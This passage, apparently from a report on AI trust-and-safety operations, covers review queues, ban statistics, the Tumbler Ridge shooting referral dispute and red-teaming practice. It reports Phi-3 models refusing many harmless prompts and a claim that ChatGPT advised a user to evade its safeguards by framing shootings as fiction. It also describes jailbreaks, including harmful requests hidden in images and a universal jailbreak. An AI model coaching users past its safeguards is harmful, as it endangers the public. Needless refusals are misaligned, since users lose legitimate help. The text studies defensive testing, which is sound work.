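Most teams would protect urgent cases by reading them first. Cases at the back of the queue then wait longer, and reviewers may never reach them. That is sensible for spam, but it makes the team depend heavily on accurate triage. If the model had labelled the man's questions about his colleague as fiction, reviewers might never have read them. Reading a daily random sample from the back of the queue would catch some of these errors.

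Urgent cases also need analysts on duty at all hours. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that covers the highest-priority cases with rotating shifts on nights, weekends and holidays. Keeping one analyst on duty takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. Keeping two on duty, so that nobody has to judge alone whether a user might kill someone, takes more than eight people.

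### Checking the reviewers' decisions

Users can appeal a wrongful ban, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a threat, so quality checks have to include dismissed cases as well as bans.

Suppose senior reviewers recheck 60 of the 3,000 cases each day without seeing the first decision. At four minutes each, this takes four hours. Over a 30-day month they make 1,800 checks, or about 32 for each of the 56 reviewers. That is enough to estimate the team's error rate, but too few per person to rank individuals. If every reviewer had the same true error rate of 5%, about four of the 56 would make four or more errors in their 32 cases by chance. When a reviewer has a high count, it would be better for a manager to check another hundred of that person's cases before considering discipline.

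Calibration meetings keep reviewers interpreting a rule the same way after it takes effect. Reviewers decide the same cases separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on, as in the policy team's test of a new rule. The most senior person should speak last, or the others may just agree with her. The policy writer should attend and write down what is decided in each case. Otherwise, reviewers on the night shift or at an outsourcing firm on another continent will keep applying the old interpretation.

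OpenAI's escalation analysts do some of this work, reviewing quality across the company's global teams and passing trends to the people responsible for policy, products, model behaviour and detection. These checks are easy to drop during a backlog because senior reviewers can clear more cases without them. The queue then gets shorter, but the number of wrong decisions may rise without anyone measuring it.

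### Finding patterns across accounts

A reviewer can judge one conversation in four minutes, but organised misuse often involves many accounts whose conversations look harmless on their own. Threat investigators look for connections between these accounts and may spend weeks on a single group.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the stages of such an investigation. Leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and how, and identify who is behind it if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve classifiers and policies. They sometimes share the findings with governments or other companies.

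The restaurant owner ordering fake reviews might turn out to be an agency with 80 accounts. An investigator could then start from an account that a case reviewer had banned and search for others that used the same payment card, were opened within minutes of it or pasted in the same template. A single link can mislead, since thousands of students may share a university network, for example, but several independent links are much stronger evidence. The investigator should also find out what the agency did with the text, because a matching review on a public website can settle the question of intent when the conversation doesn't.

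Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports on accounts that OpenAI banned for this sort of misuse. Some had links to Chinese law enforcement, and others belonged to romance scammers or to influence operations, one of which tried to smear Japan's first woman prime minister. Several users combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts, and posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials, so an investigator who looked only at the chats would have missed much of what they did.

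### Bans, appeals and reports in figures

The most recent figures from both companies cover the first half of 2026. Anthropic's come from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI's from *Trust & transparency*, except for police referrals, which Constantin reports.

| Company | What it counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts banned | January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |
| Anthropic | Appeals | January–June 2026 | 398,000 |
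| Anthropic | Bans overturned on appeal | January–June 2026 | 42,000 |
| Anthropic | Reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | 15,079 |
| OpenAI | Reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| OpenAI | Referrals to law enforcement | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |

A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals in six months, so bans rose more than sixteenfold. Harmful use may not have risen as much, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. It doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million bans were for these reasons.

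The total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent four minutes on each, Anthropic would need 840 reviewers on shift for bans alone. Probably either software makes most of these decisions or staff ban large groups of linked accounts at once. About 2,200 appeals arrive each day, which would keep 30 reviewers busy at the same speed.

The number of bans Anthropic overturned equals about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because many banned users never appeal. Some are guilty, some don't know how to appeal, and others have moved to another chatbot. Anthropic could estimate the errors by rechecking a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If 2% of those bans were wrong, that would be about 220,000 people, five times as many as won an appeal.

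Of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. OpenAI's much larger total may reflect more users, more uploaded images or better detection, but the count alone is not enough to tell which. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which OpenAI published in November, announced support for police who investigate such crimes.

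The police also send requests to the company. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months it had received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report on government requests. Staff have to answer these requests quickly but also check that they are genuine, because criminals sometimes pose as police officers to obtain someone's data.

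Counting rules can mislead readers too. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that OpenAI counts warnings under suspensions. The company also sorts user reports by what the user alleged, even if reviewers found a different violation or none.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's most heavily criticised decision about a police referral concerned Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company's vice-president of global policy confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected her account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer her, because it had not identified "credible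 and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the decision. Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

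She then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who returned did not detect her, and the company says it found the account only after the police released her name.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

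In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier. The new criteria let reviewers refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and OpenAI would have referred the June account under them, according to the letter. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its violence-detection thresholds. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

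The lawsuits make claims beyond these admissions. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports another thirty complaints in September from people who had been at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By November there were 41 lawsuits, including claims by the province and the school district.

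*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The September complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision or that investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that he oversees the investigations team and the legal department, and that public relations played no part in the decision.

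OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games.

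The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a 3 December ruling that most of the chat logs should become public, except passages on weapons and explosives. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The article also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Court filings from 8 December quote the chats and allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings, according to McQue's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026).

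If OpenAI recorded who recommended what in June 2025 and who made the decision, those records should settle much of the dispute between Kwon and the plaintiffs.

### When to call the police

The reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the violent conversations they read would end in a massacre, so a lower threshold for referral looks more obviously right in hindsight than it could have to them. Because serious violence is rare, a lower threshold would mostly add people who were never going to hurt anyone, just as most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when what it is looking for is rare.

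Armed officers might arrive at the home of one of those people, such as a teenager who was writing a story or someone in a mental health crisis who might panic. Users who learn that a chatbot reports them may also stop confiding in it, so it could no longer encourage them to get help. O'Leary's letter describes the company's task as protecting users' privacy while acting when public safety requires it.

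The strength of this objection depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI banned at around the same time, which it has not published. If there were ten others, a chance to prevent the shooting would easily have justified police visits to eleven homes. The police could hardly have investigated 10,000, though, and might never have read Van Rootselaar's name.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, or about two a day across all the countries where people use ChatGPT, which police forces can probably handle. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much the revised criteria changed. They also can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the report would be much more informative if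 it included how many cases specialists considered and what the police found.

A more specific flaw in the old threshold was that it required a risk to be imminent. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so even a reviewer who had predicted in June exactly what would happen in February would have had trouble meeting that test. The revised criteria are more flexible about what a user has to say, but OpenAI's published description still refers to "imminent and credible" risk. A better test would depend on how likely serious violence is and how bad it would be, with timing used mainly to decide how fast to act.

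A ban stops the product from helping the user, but it also ends the conversation in which the company noticed the danger, and the user may continue unobserved on another account or another company's chatbot. Reviewers should therefore consider a referral before they close the case, even when the ban is clearly justified.

Some measures stop short of calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their child's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the child's. A parent who gets the alert may not know what to do. A local crisis team might, but the company would need to find one in each region before it had a case there.

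On balance, the evidence supports a somewhat lower threshold for referring cases to the police than OpenAI used in June 2025, and OpenAI has reached the same conclusion. The evidence doesn't support automatically referring every violent conversation. A company can refer somewhat more cases for three months, ask the police what came of them and then adjust its criteria.

### Reviewers' working conditions

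Outsourcing firms can supply reviewers in many languages and time zones and add staff quickly before a launch. Outsourcing also puts another company between the reviewer and the policy writer. If the contract pays per decision, a reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on a puzzling case costs the firm money.

Much of the public evidence about reviewers' conditions comes from workers' complaints. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) notes that Meta outsourced moderation to teams in Kenya, where critics called its contractor Sama a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff. Futurism has also covered contractors who said that work for OpenAI at about $2 an hour had scarred them psychologically, and former Facebook moderators who sued the company over post-traumatic stress disorder. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how common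 such injuries are or which protections work. Finding out would take studies that follow reviewers over time and compare them with people in similar jobs who don't see disturbing material.

In its advertisement for escalation analysts, OpenAI warns of sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content and offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus shares. A full-time contractor paid $2 an hour would earn about $4,000 a year. The jobs differ in skill and responsibility, but the pay gap gives a company an incentive to send the worst material to contractors, who have the least power to object.

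A company can limit the time each reviewer spends on severely disturbing cases without adding staff. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 daily cases are severely disturbing and take 20 hours to review. Four reviewers could handle them by doing nothing else for their five productive hours. If the company limits each person to three hours, it needs seven reviewers, who can spend their other two hours on spam. However, three more people then need the training and see some of the material.

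Other sensible measures are to blur images until a reviewer chooses to see them, to let reviewers leave a queue without losing pay, and to offer counselling that is kept confidential from managers. Contracts should require the same protections at outsourcing firms. Otherwise, a company can improve conditions in its own offices while sending the worst cases to reviewers who lack these protections.

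### Meta's move to AI moderation

Replacing reviewers with AI models would spare people this material and save a lot of money. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would soon rely less on outside firms such as Accenture. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human moderators. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content.

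In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", Dupré recounts. They said that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact other teams about a problem found that those teams no longer existed.

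Meta rejected this account. It said that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. It added that users could still appeal.

Both accounts could be accurate if the AI systems do better than people in English but worse in other languages. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 90 of them in 900 English cases and ten in 100 cases in other languages. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in the other languages, it makes 72 and 15 mistakes, or 87 in total. That is 13% fewer than the human reviewers made, even though speakers of the other languages get worse decisions. These numbers are invented, but Meta could show whether something similar has happened by publishing its results for each language.

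Meta's figures come from its own tests, and its statement gives neither the underlying error rates nor the method. The staff accounts are anonymous, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may be inclined to assume the worst. But the employees' complaints are partly about what happens after a mistake, which accuracy tests don't measure. A model can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still leave users worse off if nobody is left to correct its mistakes.

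Meta's figures may not apply to chatbot companies, whose reviewers judge private conversations instead of published posts. Spam and exact copies of known images are good candidates for automation, but appeals, possible referrals to the police and random quality checks are not, at least until a company has tested its models on those tasks separately.

Keeping people on appeals also provides training data for the models. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals. If models take over appeals as well, engineers will have fewer new human decisions to learn from when slang, scams or the rules change.

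## Red-teaming as recurring work

A company learns from complaints, appeals and police cases about faults that users have already met. Red-teamers try to find faults before users do. They imitate people who want to misuse the product and people who ask innocent questions but get harmful answers. Many companies do this once, shortly before a launch, but any later change to the model, the features or the rules can introduce new faults.

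### The path of one finding

Suppose a chatbot company is about to let users upload photographs. The product enforces its rule on self-harm methods well when people type their requests, and a red-teamer wonders whether it will do so when the request is in a picture. Microsoft's red team found this kind of gap in a model that usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The team advises testers to start from a harm and work back to the ways someone might cause it, because testers who start from a clever technique are more likely to find faults of little practical importance.

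The red-teamer writes her suspicion as a claim that a test could disprove, namely that the product breaks the rule more often when a request arrives as a photograph. She sends each of 40 requests five times as text and five times as a photograph. The product breaks the rule in 4 of the 200 text attempts (2%) and 36 of the 200 photograph attempts (18%).

A colleague then repeats the photograph test from her written instructions, using the version due for release with all its classifiers switched on. He gets 31 violations out of 200, and the difference from her result could easily be chance. If he had got none, she might have tested an unfinished version or left a step out of the instructions.

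The red-teamer then rates how severe the finding is. Testers can usually reproduce, explain and judge the seriousness of a security flaw in ordinary software, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that with a chatbot they may not know how often a prompt works, why it works, or whether everyone would call the reply harmful. The red-teamer can base her rating on how bad the harm is, how often the fault appears and who is likely to encounter it. Microsoft's testers think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. This finding deserves a high rating because a teenager might photograph a page of her diary without trying to bypass any safety controls.

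Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, reports an expert's view that firms are less likely to act on faults that appear only after a long exchange, such as more than 20 turns. That is reasonable for fake reviews, since few customers would persist that long. But people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, so the length of the conversation is a poor reason to give a self-harm fault a lower rating.

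The finding now needs a named owner. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. In this case, an engineer owns the finding and decides to extract the text from each photograph and send it to the existing classifier. The model team adds similar pictures to its next training run.

After the fix, the red-teamer sends 50 new photographs and sees no violations. This doesn't show that the fault is gone. If it still appeared 2% of the time, she would have a 36% chance of seeing no violations in 50 attempts. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, she needs roughly 300 attempts without a violation. She should also send harmless photographs, such as one of a page from a recovery memoir, because a filter that blocked all handwriting would also produce no violations.

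Finally, she stores 30 of the photographs as a regression test. If the fault returned at its original rate of 18%, this test would almost certainly reveal it. If the fault returned at 2%, the test would miss it more than half the time, so the team should repeat the full test once or twice a year.

Under the decision rights proposed earlier, only she can close the finding. If she has left the company, the head of red-teaming should choose someone who had no part in the fix.

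### When the owner declines to fix it

The engineer may argue that the rule allows the replies the red-teamer found. The harm lead should settle the dispute, and the replies should go into the reference set either way. If the engineer agrees there is a fault but says fixing it would delay the launch by a month, the product executive has to choose between the delay and a signed, temporary acceptance of the risk.

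The finding stays open even after the company accepts the risk, and the red team should keep running the test because the fault may get worse. In the meantime, the company can limit the harm, for example by switching off photographs for users under 18, or hold back the whole product. OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

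Some companies do much less. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards after a red-teaming exercise and may skip this step because they are eager to launch. Ofcom also cites 2023 research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards, but five months later the chatbots were producing false narratives to the same degree. A company that doesn't retest can easily miss such a failure.

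### What different testers find and what they cost

Ofcom estimated the labour needed for internal testing using a hypothetical social media service, popular with children, that tests a new chatbot for content about eating disorders. An AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists spend 143 person-days on the test and send 10,000 prompts. That is about two-thirds of one employee's working year for a single type of harm, and it doesn't include fixing any problems found. Ofcom expects the labour needed to fall as a company gains experience.

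Outside specialists can recognise a dangerous answer that a generalist would think harmless. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI invited 50 experts to test it for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour. Their fees would have totalled $50,000 to $200,000. Crowdworkers are cheaper but usually know less about the subject. Anthropic paid 324 of them $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts.

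Snap, which owns Snapchat, ran a bug bounty through the security firm HackerOne to test its image features, paying outside hackers for each fault. It gave them about a hundred descriptions of images that the product should never create. Many of the hackers knew little about AI, according to a member of Snap's safety team, but got past the filters with creativity and persistence. Anthropic also uses HackerOne for bounties on its classifiers. Bounties work best when people can agree on what counts as a fault. A hacker paid to find forbidden images has little reason to report a chatbot's slightly bad advice to someone who is grieving.

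Government testers may get much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early classifiers, unprotected models, details of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. The testers found one universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching it alone would have left related weaknesses open. At critical times the two sides were in touch every day, so the collaboration must have taken a lot of staff time. In Anthropic's experience, bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams use deep technical knowledge to find complex faults.

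Automated tools can repeat a test far more often than people can. Microsoft's free toolkit, PyRIT, writes variations of a prompt, holds whole conversations with the product and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that AI models are good at simple scoring judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. An internal team at Google uses automated red-teaming to attack the Gemini model constantly, mainly to find security weaknesses such as obeying instructions hidden in material it reads.

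The frequencies in this table are suggestions.

| Testers | What they find best | Main cost | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Faults in how one product's parts work together | Staff time; 143 person-days in Ofcom's example | Before each major release or new feature |
| Outside specialists | Errors that only an expert would notice | Fees; perhaps $50,000–$200,000 for GPT-4 | Yearly for each serious harm, and before events such as elections |
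| Bug bounty | Many different ways around a clearly defined control | Rewards, and staff to sort the reports | All year, or for a month after a control changes |
| Government testers | Complex weaknesses, especially in national security | Staff time and deep access | For each major model or redesigned safeguard |
| Automated tools | Returning faults and variations on known ones | Computing power, and people to check the scores | After every change |

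A small deployer can't afford all five. It should probably begin with automated regression tests and a few days of work by someone who knows its users, because the provider is unlikely to have tested the model with that deployer's prompt and customers.

### Policy Vulnerability Testing and the 2024 elections

Anthropic calls its tests with outside experts Policy Vulnerability Testing. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) explains the method through questions about voting.

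Anthropic and its partners choose what to test. The experts then write prompts and try each one several times. They begin with questions an honest voter might ask, such as which identity documents Ohio accepts or how to register in Cape Town, and then try to break the policy. They record the model's answers and, for factual questions, the correct ones. Afterwards the two sides meet to agree on what to fix first.

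In the first tests on voting, the experts found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements. Anthropic drew up about ten remedies. It changed the system prompt, the training, the usage policy and the automated enforcement tools, so one set of tests created work for most of the people who maintain the controls.

Experts can't repeat such detailed work on every new model, so Anthropic gave a language model some of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more. One set contained over 700 questions about elections in the European Union. Staff judged 89% of a random sample of 64 to be relevant, which suggests that roughly 80 questions in the full set were not.

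Anthropic used this larger set to check two fixes. The first was a line in the system prompt stating the model's knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic credits with a 47.2% improvement in how the model handled that limit. The second was training the model to refer people to authoritative sources, for which Anthropic reports a 10.4% improvement. It doesn't explain whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. The evidence for the system prompt line is stronger because Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus with and without it. For the training, it compared Claude 3 Opus with the older Claude 2, which differed in many other ways.

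Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports more than a dozen rounds of this testing. During the US election period, Anthropic tested Claude's responses to misinformation every day. Even with this schedule, Anthropic had to respond to unexpected events. France called a snap election that summer, and Claude could not know the new dates because its training data ended in April. Anthropic made the limits of Claude's knowledge clearer in the system prompt and in its election banner.

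By 2026 much of the election testing was automated. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 single prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In simulated longer conversations, where someone tries step by step to run a covert influence campaign, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. The finished products have extra monitoring and a system prompt, so they may do better. Even so, Anthropic found failures in the conversations that it had almost stopped finding with single prompts.

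### Repeated testing at Microsoft and Google

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to build red-teaming into the training of Phi-3, a family of small language models. Developers prepared safety examples, trained the model on them and used standard tests to choose the most promising versions. An independent red team then attacked those versions, and the developers used its findings to prepare the next round of training. The red team played both an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content and a more skilled one who tries publicly known tricks.

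After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to prompts the red team had used. The developers had created training examples to fix specific risks the red team reported, and the paper doesn't say whether they kept the test prompts separate from those examples. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning those particular cases.

The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a public test with 250 safe prompts, Phi-3-mini refused 23% and Phi-3-small 26%. Meta's Llama 3 refused only 2.4%, yet it refused more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini, 81.5% against 75%. The paper gives no XSTest figures from before the safety training, so it is unclear how much the cycle contributed to the over-refusal. A team that runs such a cycle should measure over-refusal in every round, or it may mistake a general increase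 in refusals for an improvement in safety.

Later models needed new red-teaming exercises. A Phi-3.5 model refused most direct requests in four languages, but testers could still get harmful content from it through longer role-play. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which Microsoft's red team found several additional risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further training.

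Google told the OECD that its AI Red Team, which imitates attackers who threaten security, is separate from its Content Adversarial Red Team. Google Cloud places red-teaming for content abuse within Trust and Safety and says the findings help the security team keep up with new threats.

The content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, almost one a day, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. If each had taken 143 person-days, as in Ofcom's example, they would have needed about 230 full-time staff, so most were probably much smaller or relied heavily on software. Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, describe Google's testing as led by human expertise and supported by automation. The number of exercises would be more informative if Google also reported how many faults it found and fixed.

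### Interviews with red-teamers in China

Companies' accounts of red-teaming rarely mention managers ignoring testers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. The interviewees included company staff, outsourced testers, engineers who tested in addition to their main job, and university researchers.

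Red-teamers often joined late. Eleven participants described testing that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes. One outsourced tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise his boss was hinting that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another was on a team that paused the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. Managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

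Some testers could look only for certain words. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords, checked whether an AI system used them in comments on users' posts, and discussed only those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Checking for listed words would miss a description of self-harm that used only everyday words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would aim to be the second least compliant on AI safety.

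The testers often had little power in their organisations. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ten of the 13 participants who gave a team size said their team had ten people or fewer. A small team can find serious faults, but interns will struggle to persuade senior engineers to redesign a system unless a manager supports them.

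Eleven of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or didn't suit their work. One tester did use ChatGPT to write many versions of a single piece of misinformation, and said his team then began to lead exercises that defenders had previously dominated. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds since the interviews because of newer tools.

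Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, five were university researchers and only two were women. Few could give the managers' or defenders' side of the disputes. Some of the systems were very different from chatbots, and the government's list of sensitive terms reflects conditions in China.

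The pressure to let the defenders win is less specific to China, because it comes from testing late, close to a launch date. Ofcom heard about firms skipping repairs for a similar reason. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues add in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or to raise concerns publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, and their interviews support this. If the testers had examined the weather system while it was still a diagram, its designers could have changed it with far less work.

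### Is red-teaming just for show?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys research and recent exercises, and argues that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", although companies may use it effectively in private. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming becomes performative unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, acts on them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

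The weather system fits this description, since the testers found a serious fault and managers stopped the test. Phi-3 and Anthropic's election work are better examples, because in both cases the developers changed the model in response to the findings and measured it again.

Defenders of red-teaming reply that it finds faults no existing metric covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare it with benchmarks, fixed sets of test prompts that can measure only harms somebody has already defined. Microsoft's red-teamers connected a language model to speech software to test whether the two could carry out a telephone scam from start to finish. A test of written replies alone would have missed much of that danger. Once red-teamers have described a new harm, their colleagues can build a benchmark for it.

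This is a good argument for doing red-teaming, but it doesn't answer Majumdar and colleagues, who are concerned with what happens after a risk is found. They also accept that an organisation need not fix every risk. A finding can be useful even if the risk isn't fixed, provided it persuades an executive to delay or restrict a launch, as with Voice Engine. If the executive never sees it, users are no safer. They may be worse off if the company advertises the exercise and this makes them trust the product more. Majumdar and colleagues are therefore right, as long as "acting on" a finding includes restricting the product or knowingly accepting the risk.

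### Knowing the system without sharing its builders' assumptions

A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests, become less creative and fall into the defenders' traps. An outside expert said his manager told testers not to use attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those, though nobody could be sure without trying them.

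Anthropic found that giving government testers deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, because the testers could aim at likely weaknesses instead of searching blindly. These testers knew a great deal about the system, but they hadn't built it and had no stake in it launching on time. The Phi-3 red team was also independent of the developers who did the safety training, and it looked for harms that were not necessarily in their training data.

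Knowing the system therefore seems less of a problem than sharing its builders' habits and deadlines. A company can get much of the benefit of both an outsider's and an insider's position by testing in two stages. In the first week, the red-teamers see only what a customer sees and list possible harms themselves. They then get the documentation, classifier scores and records of earlier faults. The first stage is more likely to reveal faults that ordinary users will meet, while the second is more likely to reveal those a patient attacker could eventually find. Each report should state how much access the tester had, so that readers can judge how long a real attacker would need to find the same faults.

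Small companies may not be able to separate the roles. Several of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked systems and proposed repairs. That can work well, since the person who found a fault often understands it best, but someone else should retest the repair.

### Red-teamers' working conditions

Red-teamers read harmful material, as case reviewers do, but they also have to invent the requests for it, which can mean spending a morning imagining how a violent or suicidal person would talk.

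Most of the companies covered in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on one another or kept quiet. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women because some of the men had complained or left and the managers thought women were less likely to quit. Her account covers a single workplace, but any company can check whether the worst material is going to its most junior staff or mainly to women.

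Tired testers also do worse work. An interviewee told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. In Ofcom's cost example, three people each spend ten days analysing results, so a company following it would need to rotate them or give them other work in between.

Automated scoring can reduce how much people have to read, but someone first has to label disturbing examples to train the software. Anthropic set up online spaces where its crowdworkers could ask questions and talk to each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support and procedures that let testers step away when they need to. Such protections are harder to guarantee for outsourced workers. Gillespie and colleagues warn that when companies hand out the work in small pieces around the world, it becomes difficult to trace who does it or to enforce labour protections.

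The law also limits how testers can check safeguards against child sexual abuse material. In Britain, creating or possessing it is a crime even when the purpose is to test a safeguard, so a red-teamer told to "try everything" could be committing a crime by complying. Companies there have to test related abilities instead and take legal advice before they start.

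## Measuring whether the controls still work

Anthropic's bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but nobody outside the company can tell from this whether Claude became safer. The number of banned accounts or blocked replies goes up when more people misuse a product, when the controls catch a larger share of them, or when they wrongly flag more legitimate use.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for fake reviews in March and 1,500 in April. The table gives three possible explanations.

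| | Accounts breaking the rule | Banned correctly | Banned by mistake | Total bans | Violators left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| April, if misuse rose | 3,000 | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| April, if detection improved | 2,000 | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| April, if mistakes rose | 2,000 | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

If a product bans 500 more accounts than before, its detection may have improved or it may be making more mistakes. Only better detection leaves fewer violators on the product. If the extra bans were all mistakes, 500 more innocent customers lost their accounts and just as many violators remain. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) note in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a platform may also remove more posts because it has changed its policy.

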